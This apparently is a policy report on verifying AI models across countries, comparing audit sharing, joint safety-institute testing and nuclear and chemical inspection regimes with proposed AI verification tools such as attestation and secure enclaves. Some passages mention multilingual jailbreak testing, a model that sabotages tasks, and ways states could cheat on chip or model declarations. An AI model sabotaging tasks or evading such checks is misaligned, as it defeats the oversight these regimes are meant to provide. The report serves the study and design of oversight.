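Suppose ten countries each want an audit of the same five models, and an audit costs $1 million, roughly the lowest estimate for AAL-2. (All figures here are illustrative.) If each country runs its own audits, they spend $50 million in total. If they share one set, they spend $5 million, plus the cost of any local tests. At $100,000 per model per country, those tests would add another $5 million. Sharing would be cheaper as long as local tests cost less than $900,000 per model per country.

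Suppose each examiner misses a given serious flaw 20 per cent of the time. Two examiners who work independently both miss it 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second examiner copies the first, they both miss it 20 per cent of the time.

Most real cases lie between independent work and copying. If each examiner has a probability q of missing the flaw, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes (0 for independent work, 1 for copying), both miss it with probability q² + ρq(1 − q). With q = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, that is 12 per cent.

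| Arrangement | Cost without local tests | Chance that a given country never learns of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Every country audits alone and keeps its results secret | $50 million | 20% |
| All share one set of audits | $5 million | 20% |
| All share two sets, with ρ = 0.5 | $10 million | 12% |
| All share two independent sets | $10 million | 4% |
| All share three independent sets | $15 million | 0.8% |
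| Every country audits independently and all share the results | $50 million | About 1 in 10 million |

If ten countries each audit the same system in secret, each is no better protected than if they had shared one audit, and the total cost is ten times as high. However, separate audits would rarely all miss the same flaw, while a flaw missed by a shared audit would go unnoticed in every country.

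Extra audits help a country most when they are independent and the countries share the results.

The number of sets worth buying depends on how much harm a missed flaw would cause. If each of the five models has one serious flaw, a second independent set reduces the expected number of missed flaws from 1 to 0.2. That set costs $5 million, so it is worth buying if a missed flaw would cost the ten countries more than about $6 million in total. A third set is worth buying only if a missed flaw would cost them more than about $31 million. Extra examiners also raise more false alarms. If each examiner wrongly reports a flaw in a sound model 5 per cent of the time, ten examiners will raise at least one false alarm for 40 per cent of sound models.

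Independence is hard to achieve because two institutes may use the same test questions and software, or face the same limits on access. Recognition makes this worse, because countries need similar methods to compare results, and similar methods tend to fail in similar ways. The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science partly addresses this problem. It recommends that evaluators score answers by the same rules every time, but lets them vary the prompts and settings when they want to find out the most a model can do. Two institutes could therefore share a scoring method and still write their own questions. Planning their tests before reading each other's reports would also help.

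### The AI testing network

Governments founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network took its present name, which omits the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

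The members have run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages and whether it invented facts not in a text it had been given. They learned that small differences in how institutes ran the same test could change the result.

Singapore led the second, in early 2025. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether the models would help with crimes or breach privacy or copyright, and whether they could be jailbroken. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and were weakest against jailbreaks. Automatic graders sometimes disagreed with human ones, so an institute that relied on automatic grading alone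 could have misjudged a model in a language its staff did not speak.

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led that on cyber security. The participants focused on how to run such tests, because the methods were still too new for the scores to mean much.

These exercises resemble the early work that a recognition agreement would need, but the members have not signed one.

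| Part of an agreement | US–EU aviation | Common Criteria | AI testing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Compatible rules, with differences covered in annexes | One standard and one test method | A guide to automated tests |
| Peer review | Each agency may join the other's quality checks | National bodies monitor each other | Joint exercises, but no formal review |
| Scope | Approvals that the annexes cover | Up to EAL 2, or EAL 4 with a shared profile | No duty to accept any finding |
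| Exceptions | Each side can act at once on safety | Classified uses and choice of cryptography | Each member decides everything for itself |
| Suspension | 30 days' notice after failed talks | A national body can lose its right to issue recognised certificates | Nothing to suspend |

Part of the difficulty is that the institutes mostly report their findings and do not approve models, so another country has no certificate to accept. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two members could run the same test, get the same score and disagree about whether the model was safe enough. The network's next guidance will give particular attention to agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

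Countries could go further without identical laws. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, points out that the same evaluations could be compulsory in one place and voluntary in another. However, governments would need some confidence that their partners will keep access to models, and the American request in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI damaged that confidence.

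### Countries with little capacity to test

Most countries cannot realistically run a full set of their own audits. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 report by Dias for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America. It puts initial funding for AI trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $65 million for the British institute and $82 million for the American one in 2025. The budgets may not cover quite the same work, but India's would pay for only about two audits at $1 million each.

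Computing power is also scarce. About 75 per cent of the world's AI chip clusters are in the United States, and only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI. Renting chips from Google's cloud service costs between $500 and $64,000 a month. Skilled people often leave for better pay abroad, and some data protection laws make it hard to collect local test data.

These countries could accept findings from richer ones, as Bangladesh and Ethiopia accept Common Criteria certificates without issuing any. That would be cheap, but the findings may leave out what matters most to them. A widely used test of bias covers race, religion, gender and several other characteristics but not caste, a common ground for discrimination in India, so a model could pass it and still treat lower-caste applicants badly.

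Before they could start testing, the Indian evaluators who adapted the test had to check its questions by hand, have people judge whether each one made sense in India, translate them into seven languages, check the translations and devise new measures. India has more than 120 languages, so even this version covers only a small share of them.

Kenya is the network's only developing country, although India and China also have AI safety bodies. Dias cites a 2024 United Nations survey that found 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of seven major AI governance efforts outside the UN. These countries therefore have little say over which risks the shared tests cover. A poor country that tried to force a foreign developer to open its records might also face tariff threats, as the EU has, and would have less power to resist them.

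Dias recommends that developing countries pool their resources with each other as well as with richer states. Shared languages are a natural place to start. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could jointly pay for one good set of Kiswahili tests, which richer members of the network could also use. Each country would still have to add questions about its own laws and ethnic groups.

### Which findings travel

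| Finding | How well it travels | What may differ in the receiving country |
|---|---|---|
| The model can break into computer systems | Well | Version, settings and tools |
| Testers found no such ability | Less well | How hard the receiving country would have tried |
| Safeguards block dangerous requests | Partly | Languages and local slang |
| The model sorts reports accurately | Badly | The reports |
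| The model treats groups fairly | Badly | The groups and the meaning of "fair" |
| The use is lawful | Hardly at all | The law |
| A military system follows the rules of engagement | Hardly at all | Orders and treaty obligations |

Findings that a model has a dangerous capability are the easiest for another country to accept, because they depend mainly on the model. If UK AISI shows that a model can complete a simulated network attack, the same version with the same tools can do it in any country. A partner with the logs could rerun a few of the tasks to check the result. A finding that the model *cannot* do something is weaker, because a more skilful tester might have succeeded. Countries could therefore agree to act on each other's findings of dangerous capabilities long before they agree to rely on findings that a model lacks them.

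Another country's approval is least useful when a system must follow national rules of engagement, the orders that tell armed forces when and how they may use force. Britain, unlike the United States, has joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, so a planning system could pass every American test and still recommend a weapon that British forces may not use. The British could use the American evidence on how reliably the software reads a map or identifies a vehicle, if the terrain and sensors were similar, but they would have to test its recommendations against their own rules of engagement.

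If an ally found that the interior ministry's model sabotages tasks, the ministry could accept that finding and reject the model without further work. If the ally found no sabotage, the ministry could count that as one piece of evidence, provided its model's digital fingerprint matched that of the model the ally tested. It would still have to measure missed warnings in both languages and get its own legal advice. Its agreement with the ally should require each side to report new flaws promptly, and should let the ministry stop using the model at once without the ally's consent.

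## How rival states have inspected nuclear and chemical programmes

Mutual recognition works between countries that broadly trust each other's examiners. A rival state may be cheating, and its inspectors may be spies. Even so, governments have let rivals and international bodies inspect some of their most sensitive sites for more than sixty years. The largest of these inspection systems is nuclear safeguards, which people usually have in mind when they propose an "IAEA for AI".

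### From declaration to judgement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the United Nations, uses checks called safeguards to verify that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, declared or not.

The state first makes a **declaration** of what nuclear material it has, where it is and how each plant works, and then reports every later change. The IAEA measures the danger in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for material lost in the process. The amounts and conversion times below come from the IAEA's current glossary, and the time limits for detection come from its 2001 edition.

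| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Time limit for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, or highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

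The time limits determine how often inspectors visit. They roughly follow the conversion times, but a state that stole plutonium metal could make the parts in 7 to 10 days, well within the one-month limit. The IAEA may set longer limits for countries where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work.

For **accounting**, each plant keeps a ledger of its material, which inspectors compare with the state's reports and with what they find. Inspectors use **seals and cameras** to monitor the plant between visits. If the seal on a store is intact, they have good reason to think that nobody has opened the store, so they can spend their time elsewhere.

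Inspectors count containers, weigh some and take samples. They cannot measure everything, so they choose items at random. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A state would have to empty four to get 8 kg. Inspectors must measure 87 cans to have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those four, but only 11 for a 20 per cent chance. The IAEA has used 90 and 20 per cent as its "high" and "low" targets.

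Finally, the IAEA makes a **judgement** about the state as a whole. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts compare what the state reports, what inspectors find, and other information, including news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. One database collects public material twice a day, and each analyst keeps the entries for particular countries up to date. Analysts also identify plausible ways each country could obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material, and direct inspections towards them.

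The best result a state can get from the IAEA is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The IAEA reaches this conclusion when it has looked for signs of diversion and secret nuclear work and found none, which is weaker than proof. It did so for 72 countries for 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. For more than 100 others, it concluded only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use.

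The countries that already have nuclear weapons face much lighter checks. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States offer a list of facilities, and the IAEA selects some of them. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusion for that year covered only the selected facilities. Safeguards therefore show how states can check a promise not to build weapons, but are a poorer guide to how two nuclear powers might check each other.

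### The plutonium accounts

For each plant and period, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

If a plant handles only whole objects, such as sealed fuel rods, the difference between the amount of nuclear material recorded and the amount measured should be zero. At a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, the difference is almost never zero, because some plutonium sticks to the pipes, some leaves in the waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong.

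A plant might start the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg, ship 7,900 kg and find 560 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for would be 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kg, or five significant quantities. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 per cent when a plant of this kind closes its accounts. One per cent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the 40 kg could easily be measurement error.

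To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, an inspector has to set the alarm at 1.645 times the measurement error, or about 132 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than if nothing were missing. For the alarm to have a 95 per cent chance of sounding, a thief would have to take 3.29 times the error, or 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a similar calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT, which gave 246 kg for the Japanese reprocessing plant at Rokkasho.

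Closing the accounts every month would help somewhat. The plant would handle about 667 kg a month, with an error of 6.7 kg, so stealing 8 kg in one month would set off the alarm about a third of the time. But with twelve tests a year, an honest plant would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and each would cast suspicion on a government. A thief could also take 700 grams a month, which would add up to more than 8 kg in a year. This calculation overstates the inspectors' chances of detecting theft, because it ignores errors in measuring the stock at the start and end of each month.

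Seals and surveillance must therefore support the accounts. Cameras and radiation detectors at every exit can show whether anything left by an unauthorised route, even if nobody knows to within 80 kg how much plutonium is inside. They cannot replace the accounts, because a camera may record an authorised container leaving on schedule without revealing that it holds more plutonium than declared on its label.

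Discrepancies at real plants have taken years to resolve. By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. Most of it was probably stuck inside the equipment, but the operator refused to cut the equipment open for inspectors to check. According to Lyman, the operator gave way only after the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group where he used to work, made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent about $100 million to reduce the figure to under 10 kg. Some of the plant's accounting problems still remained, according to *Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (1998).

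A broken pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium for nine months before anyone confirmed the leak in 2005. Nobody had stolen anything, and the staff who kept the plutonium accounts were the first to notice a problem, but they took eight months to do so. The standard was to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, and this leak amounted to about 24.

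### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq's secret programme revealed a more serious weakness. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium elsewhere and doing related work in Tuwaitha buildings that inspectors did not visit. Other countries learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council imposed far more intrusive inspections.

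The accounts may have been accurate, but they covered only what Iraq had declared. The IAEA already had the legal right to check whether a declaration was complete, but in practice it had concentrated on declared sites. In 1993 it began a programme to strengthen its checks for undeclared material. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.

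Inspectors in North Korea succeeded in detecting a discrepancy in its nuclear declaration, but the governments that had to act on their findings failed to resolve it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA analysed samples and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. Inspectors then asked to see two sites that they suspected of holding waste from the separation. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

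The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

Better instruments would not have prevented North Korea's nuclear test, because inspectors had detected its false declaration 14 years earlier. Other governments never agreed on a response that would deter it from building a bomb.

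South Africa shows what inspectors can do when a government cooperates. In 1993 it revealed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. Inspectors used old operating records to check whether it had declared all the uranium it had enriched, and found no sign that it was hiding any.

### Letting inspectors in without giving everything away

Governments accepted safeguards partly because the rules left them some control. Each can decide whether to sign the **Additional Protocol**, which also requires it to declare uranium mines and related research and to let inspectors visit more places at short notice. By about 2021 it was in force in 136 states, according to the IAEA. A government with something to hide can decline to sign, but the IAEA then cannot draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. Lyman reports that the IAEA's own head of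 safeguards conceded that even these extra powers could not guarantee the discovery of every secret site.

**Managed access** lets the inspected party shield unrelated secrets as long as inspectors can still check its claim. Staff may cover a machine, switch off a screen or lead inspectors along an agreed route. If they hide too much for inspectors to check the claim, they must offer another way to do so.

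In 2004 Brazil refused to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) look freely at the centrifuges in its new enrichment plant at Resende, because it wanted to protect their design. Brazil and the agency eventually agreed that parts of the machines could stay hidden while inspectors checked the surrounding pipes and equipment. Inspectors can measure how much uranium enters and leaves a centrifuge, and how enriched it is, without knowing how the machine works. Similarly, the IAEA's accounting rules let a state ask for a separate account of the material entering and leaving a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors don't have to study the process inside.

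**Euratom**, the European Atomic Energy Community, has inspected civilian nuclear plants in its member states since before the IAEA's global system existed. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and can enforce rules on companies directly. During negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that this amounted to Western Europe inspecting itself. Under the compromise, Euratom would keep its inspectors, but the IAEA would verify their findings and reach its own conclusions. The two now do much of the work together, which saves money. The Soviet objection still has some merit, because Euratom was one of the bodies overseeing Thorp when the leak went unnoticed.

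### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil put each other's experts in charge of inspections. Both had advanced nuclear programmes under military governments in the 1970s, and neither had renounced nuclear weapons. Technical cooperation began cautiously in 1974 and grew after both countries returned to elected government in the 1980s (Dunlap, 2022, *ABACC to the future*). In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

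Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check plants in each other's countries. Most have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear sector and work for ABACC only during inspections, so they understand the equipment better than many international inspectors would, and each country has experts who have seen the other's plants. The two governments split the annual cost of about $5 million equally. According to ABACC, 98 inspectors carried out 119 inspections in 2025 and monitored material equal to 4,780 significant quantities.

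In 2024 inspectors spent 387 working days in Brazil and 156 in Argentina, although they made slightly more visits in Argentina, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Brazil probably took more days because its enrichment plants need closer attention. Equal treatment here means applying the same rules to both countries, even when this leads to far more inspection in one of them.

The IAEA also inspects Argentina and Brazil under a four-party agreement signed in 1991. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) explains that the IAEA and ABACC share equipment and follow about forty sets of common procedures, but must reach independent conclusions. Outsiders therefore do not have to trust two neighbours who might have agreed to overlook each other's cheating. But the two countries long declined to sign the Additional Protocol, partly because they considered ABACC enough,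 which limited what the IAEA could conclude about undeclared work.

ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run jointly by Argentina and Brazil, reported that it had found no evidence of a violation in 2024. That is encouraging, but the system has never had to deal with a serious violation. Inspectors report anomalies to a commission with two members from each country, and nobody knows how the commission would handle an accusation that one of the governments denied.

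Two ABACC directors told Dunlap that three conditions had made the agency possible: compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspections. Trust began among engineers and later reached the presidents. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had a bomb to give up, which probably made the agency much easier to set up. One director thought parts of the model could work in the Middle East, while the other doubted it would work outside South America.

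### An inspection that nobody has requested

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most powerful inspection right. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 12 hours to stop the inspection and needs a three-quarters majority to do so. Under managed access, the inspected state can remove sensitive papers or cover equipment.

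By July 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). A government that requests one must publicly accuse another and may have to reveal how it learned about the suspected site. The accused state can delay access for up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country, which may be long enough to move the evidence. If inspectors then find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect appears innocent.

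States have preferred gentler methods than challenge inspections. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used the treaty's procedure for requesting clarification, and Russia replied eight days later, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The OPCW has also sent special missions to countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Defenders of challenge inspections argue that the threat alone may deter cheating, but that threat has probably weakened because no government has carried it out in 28 years. Practical preparations have lapsed too. In 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country.

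Routine inspections have achieved much more. By 2023 the OPCW had overseen the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Inspectors could count shells and measure tanks of nerve agent, then watch until all of it had been destroyed.

Syria, like Iraq, showed that verifying what a state declares can miss what it leaves out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year, but President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). In May 2026, more than a year after Assad fell, inspectors working with the new government found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).

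The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 in response to Assad's cheating. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that they restored those rights in July 2026. Losing a vote is a weak punishment for gassing civilians. Members could refer the matter to the Security Council for stronger action, but Russia, Assad's ally, had a veto there.

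### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about what inspectors would be allowed to do.

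Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both numbers, three inspections a year and seven, as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither came from seismology. If scientists could not explain 70 tremors a year and one of them was a secret test, three inspections chosen at random would have a 4 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 10 per cent chance. If the Soviet Union had carried out five secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would have been about 20 and 42 per cent. Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but an American who insisted on certainty would have rejected both.

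Supporters and opponents of a nuclear test ban could also choose technical assumptions to suit their case. An explosion inside a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Opponents assumed that the Soviet Union could easily build such cavities, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and how bad it would look to get caught. Both arguments had some merit, and no one could settle the matter with the instruments of the time.

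In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could watch for violations with its own equipment. Underground tests continued for decades. From the 1970s an international group of scientists spent about twenty years developing and testing methods to detect them, before governments had agreed to a complete ban. The monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996 used much of the group's work. That treaty is still not in force, but its monitoring stations have detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced.

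### Two missiles with the same first stage

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Missiles are large and easy to count, but the treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 while allowing the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked almost the same. The factory at Votkinsk that assembled the SS-25 had also assembled the SS-20, so an SS-20 could have left in a container that supposedly held an SS-25.

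The negotiators solved this by letting up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory and watch its gates around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans could measure each large container and X-ray part of it to check the second stage, which differed between the two missiles. At bases in the field, they could use neutron detectors to distinguish an SS-20, which carried three warheads, from an SS-25, which carried one. Both methods helped inspectors tell the missiles apart while revealing little else about them.

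In March 1990 several missiles left Votkinsk without an X-ray during a dispute about how the Americans could use the machine. An X-ray that shows enough to identify a missile may also show things its owner wants to hide. Daley cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that a major reason arms control is so rare is that the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses.

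Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. The treaty had set up a commission where the two countries could discuss complaints, but it set no penalty for violations, so a country that believed the other was cheating could only keep complaining or withdraw.

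### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

Nuclear and chemical inspection regimes worked best when inspectors had something to count, each side wanted the other to keep its promise, and states could expect consequences for cheating.

| Regime | What inspectors or instruments could count | Shared interest | Agreed response to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Civilian nuclear trade, and fewer countries with the bomb | Report to the Security Council, where a veto can block action |
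| Argentina and Brazil | The same materials | Avoiding an expensive arms race with a neighbour | The offender must put things right, and the other country may suspend the treaty |
| Chemical weapons | Declared shells, bombs and tanks of agent | Getting rid of weapons that most armies no longer wanted | Loss of rights in the OPCW, then referral to the UN |
| 1963 test ban | Explosions in the air, in space and under water | Less radioactive fallout | Withdrawal at three months' notice |
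| Intermediate-range missiles | Missiles, launchers and containers | Removing weapons that could hit Europe or Moscow within minutes | Talks, then withdrawal at six months' notice |
| Biological weapons | Very little that is unique to weapons | Avoiding weapons that could infect their owners | Complaint to the Security Council |

Almost every regime is weakest at punishing violations (the last column), and the states most likely to need punishing often have a veto or an ally with one. The regimes that lasted depended more on each side wanting to keep them than on any penalty.

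The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but still has no standing system of inspections. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow. A silo is large, fixed in place and has one purpose, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. Inspectors also cannot usefully track quantities of a microbe, because a few cells can grow into a large stock within days.

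Governments began negotiating an inspection protocol for biological weapons in 1995. Besides the technical obstacles, they disagreed about commercial secrets, export controls and the protection of biodefence research. American officials also thought the proposed inspections would not catch a determined cheat, while supporters replied that some inspections would be better than none. The negotiations lasted until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

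The strongest evidence for both sides comes from the Soviet Union, which helped to create the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave other countries no right to send inspectors. When British and American experts visited several Soviet laboratories in January 1991, they saw huge fermenters and a chamber for testing explosives, all of which their hosts explained as civilian equipment. The visitors left convinced that the programme was real, but Russia did not admit it until the following year.

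## Verifying AI claims between states without exposing secrets

An AI model is even easier to reproduce than a microbe, because anyone who obtains its weights can copy them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the physical limits on moving nuclear material do not apply to weights. A state could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and keep copies elsewhere.

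Advanced chips are more like uranium, because frontier developers need huge numbers of them and very few companies can make them. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but computations leave no physical traces, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) note in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. The same chips could run a shopping assistant during the day and plan air strikes at night.

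A state's AI can also become more capable without a new training run. Daley gives the example of reasoning models, which can gain new abilities when they get more computing time for each answer. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on the computing power used for training. If they halved the amount needed for a given result every year, after three years a run just under the limit would achieve what once took eight times as much.

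### Four claims that a rival might check

| Claim by state A | Why state B would want to check it | What B could examine | How A could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have 100,000 advanced chips" | The number limits how fast A can train a model | Sales records, serial numbers, the chips themselves | Keep more chips at a secret site |
| "We have declared every large training run" | B wants warning of new abilities | Records from A's data centres | Split a run between several sites |
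| "This is the model we use" | A test result means little if A uses a different model | A digital fingerprint of the model | Run another model on undeclared servers |
| "It passed the agreed test" | B wants evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability | A test on a machine that both sides have checked | Submit a weaker model |

The number of chips matters because the total computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. Suppose A must declare any run above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that several governments have used or considered. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips will reach the threshold in about 29 days. An inspector who came once a year might arrive long after A had trained the model and copied it.

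Nuclear inspectors can time their visits by estimating how long a state would need to make a bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody can yet make such an estimate for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly.

### Fingerprints and signed reports

With a **cryptographic commitment**, A can commit to one version of its model without showing it to anyone. A runs the weights through a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same string or to recover the weights from the string. A gives B the string and keeps the file.

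If B might guess what is in the file, A should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise B could hash every open-weight model and find out whether A was using one of them.

Commitments are ready to use because they rely on hash functions, which ordinary software already uses. But a matching fingerprint shows only that two files are the same, not that A's servers are running that file.

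For that, B needs **hardware attestation**, in which a chip signs a statement of what software or model it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. B sends a new random number that must appear in the signed report, so A cannot send an old report. B then compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If the software is public, B can work out the expected hashes by building its own copy.

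B must trust that the manufacturer has kept the keys safe and is not helping A to cheat. Two companies may accept this, but it is much harder for rival states. The main suppliers of this technology, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are American, so China would have to trust companies that the US government can give orders to. A would also have the chips in its own building, where its engineers could try to extract the keys.

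Reviews of commercial systems have had mixed results. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems in a system that lets an AI process WhatsApp messages without Meta seeing them. Eight of these might have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. NCC Group (2025), a security company, found no major vulnerabilities in a Google system. Neither review shows how well such a system would withstand a major power's intelligence service. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates attestation of this kind as "near-term", and *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, an American research nonprofit, warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

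### Records of computing

B could avoid relying on A's chips by monitoring the cables instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that devices on the cables hash and time-stamp all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. A can later be asked to show that its declared work matches the hashes. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design, in which a secure environment reruns samples of the work to check whether A described it correctly.

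Rerunning a computation is a good check only if it always gives the same answer. AI chips seem to add slight random variation, so a cheater could blame any mismatch on that. But *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a model's outputs are exactly repeatable if the checker knows certain details of how the model ran.

B can check a random sample of A's records instead of all of them. If 1 per cent of the records are false, the chance of missing every false one in n random checks is 0.99ⁿ, so B needs about 230 checks for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Large training runs are easier to catch than small ones because A would have to falsify more records to hide them.

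These designs are still at the research stage, and they cover only data centres where B has installed its devices. B would need satellite images, purchase records or a whistleblower to find a secret data centre. Inspectors faced the same problem with Iraq's undeclared nuclear work.

### The OpenMined demonstration

A test is harder to keep private than a fingerprint because both sides have secrets to protect. A wants to hide its weights, while B wants to hide its questions, partly because A could train the model on them and partly because a test about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that computer code can do this inspection better than a person. Both sides can read the code beforehand and make sure it keeps only the result, whereas a human inspector remembers what they see.

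In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic. They used a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the steps:

1. Each organisation uploaded its asset to its own server, along with a fake version that a researcher could use to write the test code.
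2. Both organisations read the code, checked the enclave's signed report and approved the test.
3. The real assets travelled to the enclave through an encrypted connection, and the test ran.
4. Only the researcher who had started the test received the results, and the enclave then shut down.

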